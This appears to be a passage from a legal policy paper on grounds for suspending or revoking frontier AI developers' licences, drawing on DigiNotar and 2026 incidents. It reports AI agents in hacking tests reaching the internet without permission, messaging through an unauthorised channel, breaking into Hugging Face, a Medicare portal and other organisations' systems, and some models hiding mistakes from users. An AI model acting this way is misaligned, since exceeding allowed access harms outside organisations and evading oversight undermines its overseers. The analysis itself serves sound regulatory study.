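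If a licence required a developer to "meet level 4", a tribunal would have to guess whether the defences could have stopped an intelligence agency. RAND also suggests measures for each level, and a licence could require those instead, because an inspector can check them. The law would still have to specify who needs which level. If only models with dangerous abilities needed level 4, the ground would be mixed. A single level for every company above a spending threshold would avoid this, but it would make some companies guard models that no state would bother to steal.

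Two statements from 2026 show how hard it is to place developers on the scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced more isolated test environments, tighter control over access to model weights and continuous testing of network boundaries. Anthropic said that it ran a set of cybersecurity evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. An inspector could check each of these measures, but neither statement is a claim to meet level 3 or level 4. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's published safety framework to cover the security of its weights.

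American defence contractors can already lose permission to do classified work because of poor security. A company needs a facility security clearance before it can work with classified information, and a Defense Department agency inspects how the company protects that information. If the company leaves serious weaknesses uncorrected, the agency can invalidate or revoke the clearance without having to show that a spy obtained anything. Invalidation generally bars the company from new classified work until it fixes the weaknesses.

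The government also does not have to argue about how damaging a particular secret would be, because officials classified the information beforehand. An AI law could similarly have an official decide in advance how much protection a model needs. The company could challenge that decision at the time, and a later hearing would concern only whether it provided the protection. The model's capability would still affect how much protection was required, but the licence hearing would not have to assess it. The comparison is limited because a contractor without a clearance can still serve its commercial customers, while a developer without a licence might have nothing left to sell.

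### DigiNotar

In 2011, a Dutch regulator ended the registration of DigiNotar, a company that issued digital certificates, because of its poor security. Browsers use these certificates to check, for example, that a site is really Google's. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services and "qualified" certificates, which gave electronic signatures the legal force of handwritten ones. The security company VASCO had bought DigiNotar that January for €10 million (Lamandé, 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.*).

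*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on DigiNotar. An intruder entered the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder took over all eight certificate servers and issued at least 531 false certificates.

DigiNotar's staff discovered some of the false certificates on 19 July during a routine check. They cancelled these, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the intrusion. On 28 July they learned that a computer in Iran had checked one of the false certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

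The staff had missed a false certificate for Google. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic to Google's services. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but warned that this was only a rough guide to the number of people affected. The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted his browser's warning on a Google support forum.

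DigiNotar was bankrupt 23 days later. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and DigiNotar's board appointed a director to run operations on the state's behalf. Most browser makers still accepting its certificates then stopped. On 13 September the telecoms regulator, OPTA, decided to end DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates from noon the next day. Frantzen (2011) put the number of qualified certificates at about 4,200. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court declared it bankrupt the next day. VASCO (2011) estimated its own losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, before any claims against it.

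The bankruptcy is weak evidence of what losing a registration does by itself, because the browser makers acted before the regulator. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for permanently removing DigiNotar from Mozilla's software: the company had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could establish how many existed, and attackers were using them. A strict-liability rule would have treated DigiNotar the same as Comodo, another certificate authority, which had also issued certificates wrongly earlier that year but contained the problem, reported it immediately and worked with Mozilla to block the certificates.

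OPTA's reasoning is more useful to someone drafting an AI law. *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012) sets out that reasoning and rejects objections from DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee. OPTA did not supervise ordinary website certificates, including the false Google one, so it had to show that DigiNotar had failed to protect its qualified certificates, although investigators had no proof that anyone had forged one.

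The regulator relied on facts from Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*. Prins (2011) found that a single username and a weak password gave access to every certificate server, and that the servers his team examined had no antivirus software. Dutch law required providers to use properly secured systems and take adequate measures against forgery. A provider that met a named European technical standard was presumed to comply.

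The trustee objected that DigiNotar's audits had never criticised the shared login arrangement. OPTA answered that the lack of criticism did not prove compliance, and that DigiNotar had broken the standard's rules on limiting access and separating roles. The trustee also doubted that antivirus software or central logging would have stopped the intruder. OPTA replied that DigiNotar had to have such protections whether or not someone could defeat them. It would have found DigiNotar's systems inadequately secured even if nobody had broken in.

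The break-in affected the sanction. Dutch law let OPTA give a company time to correct some failings, and DigiNotar's trustee argued that the company should have had that chance. OPTA gave DigiNotar about 24 hours' notice and no time to correct anything, because an intruder had reached the server for qualified certificates and nobody could still guarantee that the certificates were genuine. Notaries and bailiffs asked a court in The Hague to let them keep their certificates until they had replacements, and the court refused.

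OPTA did not need proof that anyone had misused a qualified certificate. Similarly, an AI regulator would not need to prove that thieves had run a stolen model or establish what the model could do. The remedies are less comparable, because ending DigiNotar's registration forced it to withdraw certificates that people could no longer trust, while revoking a developer's licence would not recover stolen weights. The main security reason to revoke would be the risk that the company's next model would be stolen too, so uncorrected security faults would matter more than the theft itself.

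DigiNotar also kept most of its logs on the servers the intruder controlled. Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so it could not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened. A licence should therefore require developers to store security logs where an intruder cannot change them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well several models could hack with some of their usual safeguards removed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems.

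A strict-liability ground would clearly be met, because OpenAI has publicly accepted that its models did this. The evidence of negligence is also strong. In late May one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, and exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to that channel. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, made repairs and resumed testing. By 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

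OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI would have a defence, because some of the software flaws involved were previously unknown and nobody could have fixed them in advance. The leaders who handled the July incident also did not know what their colleagues had noticed in May, or why it mattered. This ignorance would help OpenAI only if the legal test were what those leaders knew, regardless of what their colleagues knew.

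In the technical report, as Axios quotes it, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In its public summary of the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have." The difference could matter at a hearing, because OpenAI admits in the first version that it had useful information and comes close to admitting fault in the second.

OpenAI might also argue that nobody could have expected agents to behave this way, which would invite evidence about their capabilities. But the test was meant to find out how well the models could hack, so the company had reason to prepare for them to be very good at it. Its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. A tribunal could rely on both facts without testing any model.

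The case would be simpler still if the licence named a standard. After the intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and wrote new rules for its staff. Staff are now expected to pause the activity when the most severe kind of alert arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If a licence contained that rule, an inspector could compare the time of each alert with the time of each pause. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Copying that capability threshold into a licence would create a mixed ground, which the licence could avoid by requiring the monitoring in every test of hacking ability.

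The first response in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, relied on capability instead. Asianet Newsable reports that the bill, introduced days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems "deemed capable of causing catastrophic harm." To use that power, officials would have to decide what OpenAI's agents could do, whereas a ground based on the developer's conduct would let them act on the warnings that OpenAI missed.

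### When a contractor runs the test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that these involved six runs. The earliest dated from April, and PBS reports that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

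Meta and Google later made similar admissions. In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and describes the victim as an undisclosed organisation. The News reports that Meta was investigating. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May.

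All these tests involved Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several leading developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular that had left models with internet access. Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape." OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that it was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients.

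A regulator could prove each of these breaches from logs and the companies' own statements, without any finding about the models' capabilities. Under strict liability, the breaches would have been grounds for suspending or revoking the licences of Anthropic, Meta and Google. Fault is harder to prove, because the developers can say that someone else left the connection open.

There are good reasons to hold the developer responsible anyway. It chose the contractor and supplied the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. If a contractor's error were a complete defence, developers could avoid responsibility for their riskiest tests by paying others to run them. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility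 were ours alone," although this is not an admission of legal fault.

A rule that held developers responsible for every contractor's mistake could put the licences of several of the largest developers at risk because of errors at one contractor. It would also discourage developers from using outside testers, which a regulator would normally want them to do.

A fairer rule would hold the developer responsible for its own checks. Before a test of hacking ability, the developer would have to confirm and record that the model could not reach the internet. It would also have to monitor the model during the test and review the transcripts within, say, a week afterwards. A developer that did all this, rather than relying on the contractor's word, would have a defence if the contractor later changed a setting without telling it. Under such a rule, the gap between Anthropic's first incident in April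 and its review in July would be evidence of a breach. Reviewing so many transcripts so quickly would probably require software, which could miss things, so the rule should require a competent review rather than a perfect one.

A contract between a developer and its evaluator cannot settle who answers to the regulator. ComplexDiscovery advises companies that buy AI models to ask how the developer and its evaluators divide responsibility and liability. A contract might make Irregular pay for the damage, but the developer's licence would still be the one at risk. Unless the law also licensed evaluators, Irregular would have no licence to suspend, and the regulator would have to pursue the same fault separately through each of Irregular's clients. The FRONTIER Act's licences for auditors might not help, because they cover firms that assess a developer's safety precautions, and a contractor hired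 only to run hacking tests might not need one.

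## Concealed incidents and false statements to the regulator

Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. If the victim is unaware of a breach, a regulator will usually learn of it only if the developer reports it. The developer can conceal the breach by staying silent or by sending a false report. A licensing law needs a separate ground for each, because they require different proof.

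To prove that a company failed to report an incident, the regulator must show that the law required a report of that kind of incident, that a responsible person at the company knew of it, and that the deadline passed without a report. To prove a false statement, the regulator must show what the company stated, that the statement was false and material, and that the company had whatever state of mind the law requires.

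Suppose an outsider copies a developer's model weights, the security team finds out on Monday morning, and the law requires a report within 72 hours. If the regulator has received nothing by Thursday morning, it can prove concealment without testing the model, using its own inbox to show that no report arrived and the security team's messages to show that the company knew. If the company instead reports on Wednesday that the outsider tried to copy the weights and failed, the report is on time but false. To prove that the company lied, the regulator again needs no model test, only the transfer logs showing that the copying succeeded and evidence that whoever approved the report had seen them.

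### Half-truths, honest mistakes and trivial lies

A company can mislead a regulator by omission, for example by reporting that an outsider entered one of its servers but not that the server held the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would forbid developers to knowingly "convey a false impression," which should cover such omissions, but only in the public report that a developer issues with each new model. The bill's reporting section has no matching ban for confidential reports on safety incidents, where a lie could stop officials from responding to a theft. General criminal law might still punish such a lie. A licensing law could avoid the gap by applying the ban to everything a licensee tells the regulator, including its answers to inspectors.

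Honest mistakes need different treatment from deliberate lies. Staff write the first report of an incident before they fully understand it, so some of it will probably be wrong. If a company could lose its licence for any material error, its lawyers would hold the report back until they were certain of every line. But a rule that covered only deliberate lies would let a company send a careless report and deliberately avoid checking it.

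A duty to correct would deal with both problems. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend their incident reports "as necessary" but sets no deadline. If a licensee had to correct a report within 72 hours of learning it was wrong, the regulator could excuse the original error and act only if staff discovered the mistake and left it uncorrected. An engineer's email pointing out the mistake would be strong evidence that the licensee knew about it.

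Drafters must also decide whether a deliberate lie about something unimportant should be grounds for suspending or revoking a licence. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a false statement to be material, which protects a company whose manager overstates the size of the security team by one person. The argument for counting such lies is that the regulator relies on the company's word for facts it cannot check, and a manager who lies about small things may lie about large ones. The argument against is that a hostile official could search years of correspondence for a pretext to act against the company.

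A materiality requirement already covers many of the cases that worry supporters of the stricter rule, because a fact can be material even if it turns out to be harmless. Suppose managers hide a break-in and investigators later find that the intruder took nothing. The break-in was still material, because the regulator would have sent inspectors if it had known. A law could keep the materiality requirement and punish trivial lies with a warning or a fine.

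### Which incidents a developer must report

Concealing an incident is unlawful only if the company had a duty to report it. The FRONTIER Act would create several reporting duties with different deadlines.

| What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
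| A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering it | A law enforcement agency |
| Catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The Under Secretary |
| Risk assessments for a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public |

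A company would have to report the date of an incident, why it was a critical safety incident and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Harm counts as such an incident only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent broke into a government website and read some files, the break-in would therefore probably qualify only as "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

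Australia is considering a broader reporting duty. A government review recommended that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned (unintended) model behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has accepted the recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, as CNA reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

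Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. If Reuters is right, a regulator could prove that OpenAI knew about the activity and didn't disclose it, but would have no case unless the law required a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the argument would again be about what "loss of control" means.

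The same month, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six examples. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company as saying no industry-wide framework with explicit standards existed. Under the rules, staff flag possible incidents and the company's safety leaders decide which to investigate. A regulator could not use these rules to prove concealment, because the company makes that decision and can change the rules.

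But a very broad legal duty to report would also create problems. OpenAI's six examples include models that hid mistakes from users and a model that uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. Large developers may see behaviour like this often. If a company could lose its licence for failing to report any one case, almost every developer would be breaking the law, and the regulator could choose which of them to punish.

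A licensing law could use two lists of reportable incidents. The longer list would cover misaligned behaviour of every kind, and a missed report would normally lead to a small penalty. A developer could lose its licence over a missed report only if the incident was on a much shorter list, which would include stolen weights, unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, and deaths. A tribunal could usually establish from logs and witnesses whether one of those had happened.

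The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents, which would make any gap in a federal definition matter more. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. If a federal court decided that an agent's break-in was not a loss of control, a state might have no power to require the developer to report it.

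### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

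The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It got into the Medicare portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States) and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September.

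About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in internally, a delay in discovery, and another 29 passed before the email, a delay in disclosure.

A company can conceal a breach only if it knows about it. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, it found the breach while reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator could ask why nobody noticed in June, but that failure could reflect poor monitoring rather than dishonesty. To treat the first delay as concealment, the regulator would need evidence that someone responsible knew before August, and none has emerged.

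The second delay is closer to this ground for suspension or revocation, because OpenAI knew about the incident and had not told the victim. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar reason to a parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner."

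OpenAI's silence was still not unlawful, because the company had no duty to report. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was currently at their discretion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. That claim may be too strong, since the federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

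If Australia had instead required a report within 72 hours of any unauthorised entry into a government system, and that period had begun on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August. OpenAI's email would have been 26 days late. Kwon's explanation would not be a defence if the deadline ran from when the company reasonably believed an incident had occurred, as it does under the FRONTIER Act. The company could have sent a short report by 15 August and amended it later. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information."

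The FRONTIER Act might have done little to help Australia. OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it counted as a loss of control, and the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department. The bill's incident-reporting rules don't require a developer to tell the victim. A licensing law should therefore require developers to notify both the regulator and the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

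Missing a deadline by 26 days would not by itself prove an intent to hide the incident. To prove that, a regulator would need something like a message in which a manager decided to keep quiet until the company had prepared its public statement, and the evidence released so far contains no such message. OpenAI said in its email that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, described the files the model had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which a company determined to hide the break-in would have had little reason to do.

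OpenAI also drew criticism for whom it notified. It wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and Albanese called how it gave notice unacceptable. Kwon said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until 19 September. A reporting law should name one address that officials monitor day and night, and require them to send the company a receipt. Otherwise a company could argue that it reported on time while the agency argues that it never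 saw the report.

The email also shows how hard it can be to prove that a statement is false. OpenAI wrote that its review "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Services Australia reached the same view, and nobody has produced evidence against it. But if evidence of such access turned up later, OpenAI's statement could still be true, because it describes what the review had found. A regulator that wanted a definite answer would have to ask what the company had and had not searched, and whether the missing logs could have shown access to patient records. It would be easier to prove that an answer to one of these questions was false.

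### When a company has no reason to look

If the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when a company learns of it, the company has a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching a huge archive of old test and training runs. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on this search, using around 7,000 specialised processors, and had notified more than 100 organisations. A rival that did not search would avoid this expense and would not have to report the incidents it had missed.

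The law could instead start the reporting period when a competent developer should have known about the incident. That would cover developers who deliberately avoid finding out, but the tribunal would have to decide how much searching is reasonable, and experts would disagree. A separate duty to monitor tests and review old runs would be easier to apply. The regulator could then punish a developer for neglecting those checks without proving that an incident had occurred.

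OpenAI's later conduct suggests that developers can detect and report incidents quickly. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitored models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounded if one used the internet improperly. When another agent hacked a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. One case is not much evidence, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time, but it weakens the argument that 72 hours is too short for a first report.

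### The cost of hiding an incident

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. A company in that position knows that reporting the incident will bring bad publicity and perhaps a penalty, while hiding it may have no consequences. If an honest report can also lead to revocation, the law may give companies more reason to hide incidents.

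Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $200 million in penalties, repairs and lost customers. If the company hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless

> cost of being caught × 0.20 > $200 million.

Dividing both sides by 0.20 shows that being caught must cost the company more than $1 billion. If the penalty were $600 million, hiding the incident would cost an average of $120 million (20% of $600 million), and the company would save $80 million by staying silent.

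The $1 billion is the total cost of being caught. If the company would still have to pay the original $200 million after being caught, the extra penalty for concealment would need to exceed $800 million. If concealment let the company avoid that cost permanently, the penalty alone would need to exceed $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act caps the fine for breaking its reporting rules at $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. A developer would have to hide one incident for 1,000 days before the fine could reach $1 billion. If its licence were suspended, a developer with sales of $20 billion a year would lose that much revenue in about 18 days.

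Real companies do not know the chance that a hidden incident will be detected, and may underestimate it. The managers who decide to hide an incident may also have left by the time anyone finds out, so a penalty that falls only on the company may not worry them. Both problems suggest that the penalty should be higher than the calculation implies, or that some of it should fall on the managers themselves. On the other hand, some managers will report an incident because the law requires it, whatever the calculation shows.

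If reporting an incident can lead to revocation, a company may do better by hiding it, even if the regulator always revokes the licence when it detects concealment. Suppose the licence is worth $50 billion to the company. With a 20% chance of detection, hiding an incident costs an average of $10 billion. If reporting the same incident carries a 30% chance of revocation, reporting it costs an average of $15 billion. The regulator cannot raise the penalty for concealment much further, because it already takes away the whole licence.

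In this example, a company is better off reporting an incident only if the chance of revocation after an honest report stays below 20%, the chance that someone exposes a hidden incident. The regulator can lower the chance of revocation by being lenient towards companies that report, or raise the chance of exposure by making it easier for others to reveal what a company hides.

### Lenience for prompt reports

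Lenience works by lowering the cost of reporting an incident. If it cuts the company's cost of reporting promptly from $200 million to $100 million, and the chance of detection is still 20%, being caught needs to cost only $500 million to make concealment unprofitable.

| Cost of reporting | Chance of detection | Being caught must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 20% | $1 billion |
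| $100 million | 20% | $500 million |
| $200 million | 50% | $400 million |
| $100 million | 50% | $200 million |

HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, although the government has not settled the reporting period. Mozilla applied similar reasoning when it removed DigiNotar but kept Comodo, which had reported its problem at once.

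Waiving penalties removes only part of the cost of reporting an incident. If $80 million of the $200 million comes from customers leaving, an honest company still loses $80 million when the regulator waives every penalty. Confidential reporting could reduce that loss too. The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, restrict them to officials who need to know, and publish only anonymous totals each year. But the victim of a break-in needs to know about it and may announce it.

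*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also discusses whether a regulator or another agency should receive the reports. Developers might report near misses more freely to a body that cannot punish them. The regulator needs to hear directly about a stolen model or a break-in because it may have to act that week. A licensing system could send near misses to a separate agency and serious incidents to the regulator.

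Lenience also weakens a company's reason to prevent incidents. Suppose that $15 million of extra security would lower the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points. If a breach costs the company $200 million, the security saves it $20 million on average and is worth buying. If lenience cuts the cost of a breach to $100 million, the same security saves only $10 million on average, and a company that considers only its own costs will not buy it. The regulator can partly make up for this by inspecting security before anything goes wrong and penalising companies that lack the protections they should have.

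Deciding who should qualify for lenience is harder. If it covers everyone, a company that ignored an urgent warning for eight months can escape serious consequences by reporting the resulting theft on time. But excluding careless companies would give those with the most to hide less reason to report. A workable rule might protect a company from losing its licence over an incident it reported promptly and completely, unless managers caused the incident deliberately. The regulator could still order repairs, impose a reduced fine or suspend dangerous work until the company fixed the fault.

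The protection should shrink with time rather than disappear when the deadline passes. Otherwise a company that misses the deadline by a day loses as much protection as one that stays silent for a year, and has no reason to come forward. A company that reported four weeks late, but before anyone else had found the incident, might lose half its reduction, while one that confessed only after a journalist called would get no reduction. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

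### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can, because some of them already know about the incident. Suppose ten people know and each has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 7%, the overall chance rises to about 52%. As the table shows, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% cuts the necessary cost of being caught from $1 billion to $400 million, even without lenience.

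Assuming that employees decide independently whether to report an incident overstates the chance that one of them will. Ten colleagues on the same team may have the same manager, fear dismissal and hold a lot of company stock, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too. Legal protection has to address these pressures, for example by forbidding companies to dismiss staff or cancel their shares for reporting, and by voiding any contract that stops them from speaking to the regulator.

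The FRONTIER Act would open its confidential reporting channel to any member of the public, presumably including a developer's employees. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from anyone else. The Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no protection for whistleblowers in its summary of the bill. Employees might therefore lose their jobs over reports that the Under Secretary never reviewed.

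A whistleblower can also provide evidence of who knew about an incident and when, which is the hardest thing for a regulator to prove. An employee may have been in the meeting where managers discussed it. She may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the regulator should use her account to decide which records to demand and should not revoke a licence on her word alone.

A company's claim to lenience should depend partly on whether it reported the incident before an employee did. If it could still get the full reduction in its penalty after an employee had gone to the regulator, it could safely wait to see whether anyone did. If it had to report first, and ten employees knew of the incident, managers would have to consider that any of them might report it by the next morning.

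## Breaches of process duties and refusal to cooperate with inspectors

A licensing law could allow a developer's licence to be suspended or revoked if the developer ignores its own safety rules or keeps out the inspectors who would notice. A developer can do either while still reporting every incident on time.

Rules about safety procedure are usually process duties, which require a company to carry out a step, such as commissioning an audit, whatever the result. The regulator proves a breach by showing that the company did not carry out the step, so it rarely needs to test a model.

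### Five duties and their proof

| Duty | What would prove a breach | What the company would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework | The framework's text, compared with release logs, approvals and minutes | Whether the text required the missing step |
| Commission a yearly audit | No signed report by the due date, or payments that gave the auditor a stake in the result | Whether the auditor was independent and competent |
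| Keep records | A gap in a series that the company had to keep | Whether the loss was an accident |
| Name a responsible officer | No name on file, or emails showing that colleagues bypassed her | How much authority she needed |
| Protect whistleblowers | A contract that forbids reports, or a dismissal soon after one | Why the company dismissed the employee |

The FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Implementing the framework is a separate duty from writing it, so a company that published a good framework but never hired anyone to run it would have failed to implement it, even if no model had yet reached a stage where the framework required a decision.

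The bill would also require a yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework. The developer could not hire an auditor in which it had a financial interest, or tie the fee to the findings. Share registers or the audit contract would prove a breach of these rules. The auditor would also have to have or hire people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but whether it had done so is more open to argument, because few people have much of that expertise.

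The bill does less to make anyone answerable. A developer would name three points of contact, and the first, who would be responsible for receiving inquiries, could be a junior lawyer with no say over releases. The annual auditor would have to assess how the company designates and empowers senior staff to carry out the framework, but the bill does not require any one of them to have the power to stop a release. A licence could require a senior officer to have that power. An inspector could then check whether the release system needs the officer's approval to proceed, and whether anyone has released a model over her objection.

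Breaches of a whistleblower duty are the hardest of the five to prove, because they usually depend on motive. Suppose an engineer with four years of good reviews tells the regulator about a skipped safety check, and her manager dismisses her nine days later, citing poor performance. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that she was dismissed for the report. Under American law on corporate fraud, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A breach is easier to prove when it is written into a contract, such as a severance agreement that forbids former staff to speak to the regulator, because a tribunal only has to read the agreement.

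### Isolated lapses and patterns

Any company with enough paperwork will sometimes make mistakes in it. Suppose two developers must record a safety approval before each release. One makes 200 releases in a year, counting small updates, and misses two approvals, a rate of 1%. The other makes ten releases and misses four approvals, a rate of 40%. If the law allowed revocation after three missed approvals in total, the second developer could lose its licence that year, but the first could also lose its licence the following year if it continued at the same rate.

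The number of missing records can also mislead in other ways. If a software fault deletes 150 approval records in one night, the company has made one mistake. If managers halve the safety team's budget, that one decision might lead to a late audit, a vacant officer's post and a month of missing logs, which look like minor breaches of three separate duties.

A regulator trying to prove a pattern of breaches would look at the share of cases in which the company broke the rule, what caused the breaches and whether the company had been warned. Timing can also help. Four missed approvals scattered through the year suggest carelessness, but if all four fell in the weeks when competitors were launching models, that suggests managers skipped the check when it was inconvenient. A law could define a pattern as a second breach of the same duty within 24 months of a written warning about it, or a breach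 in more than a tenth of the cases where the duty applied. These thresholds are arbitrary, but a company could tell when it was approaching them.

Yearly audits would supply much of this history. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have to describe each material deviation from the framework and the company's reasons for it. Three consecutive reports of the same deviation would be good evidence that the company knew of the problem and tolerated it.

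Some single breaches deserve more than a warning. If a director orders staff to release a model after the safety officer has refused approval, the breach is deliberate even if it happens only once. The law should let the regulator act on one deliberate breach of an important duty and require a pattern only for careless breaches.

### When the company rewrites its own rules

A duty to follow a framework holds a company only to commitments it wrote itself. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

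If a licence had required Anthropic to follow its published framework, training a model without adequate safeguards would have been a breach in January but lawful in March if a competitor was close behind. Anthropic broke no duty by changing the framework, because it was voluntary and the company was free to amend it.

There are legitimate reasons to let companies make such changes. A developer may believe that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, which they cannot do if every old promise binds them permanently. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so a regulator cannot presume that each revision is an improvement.

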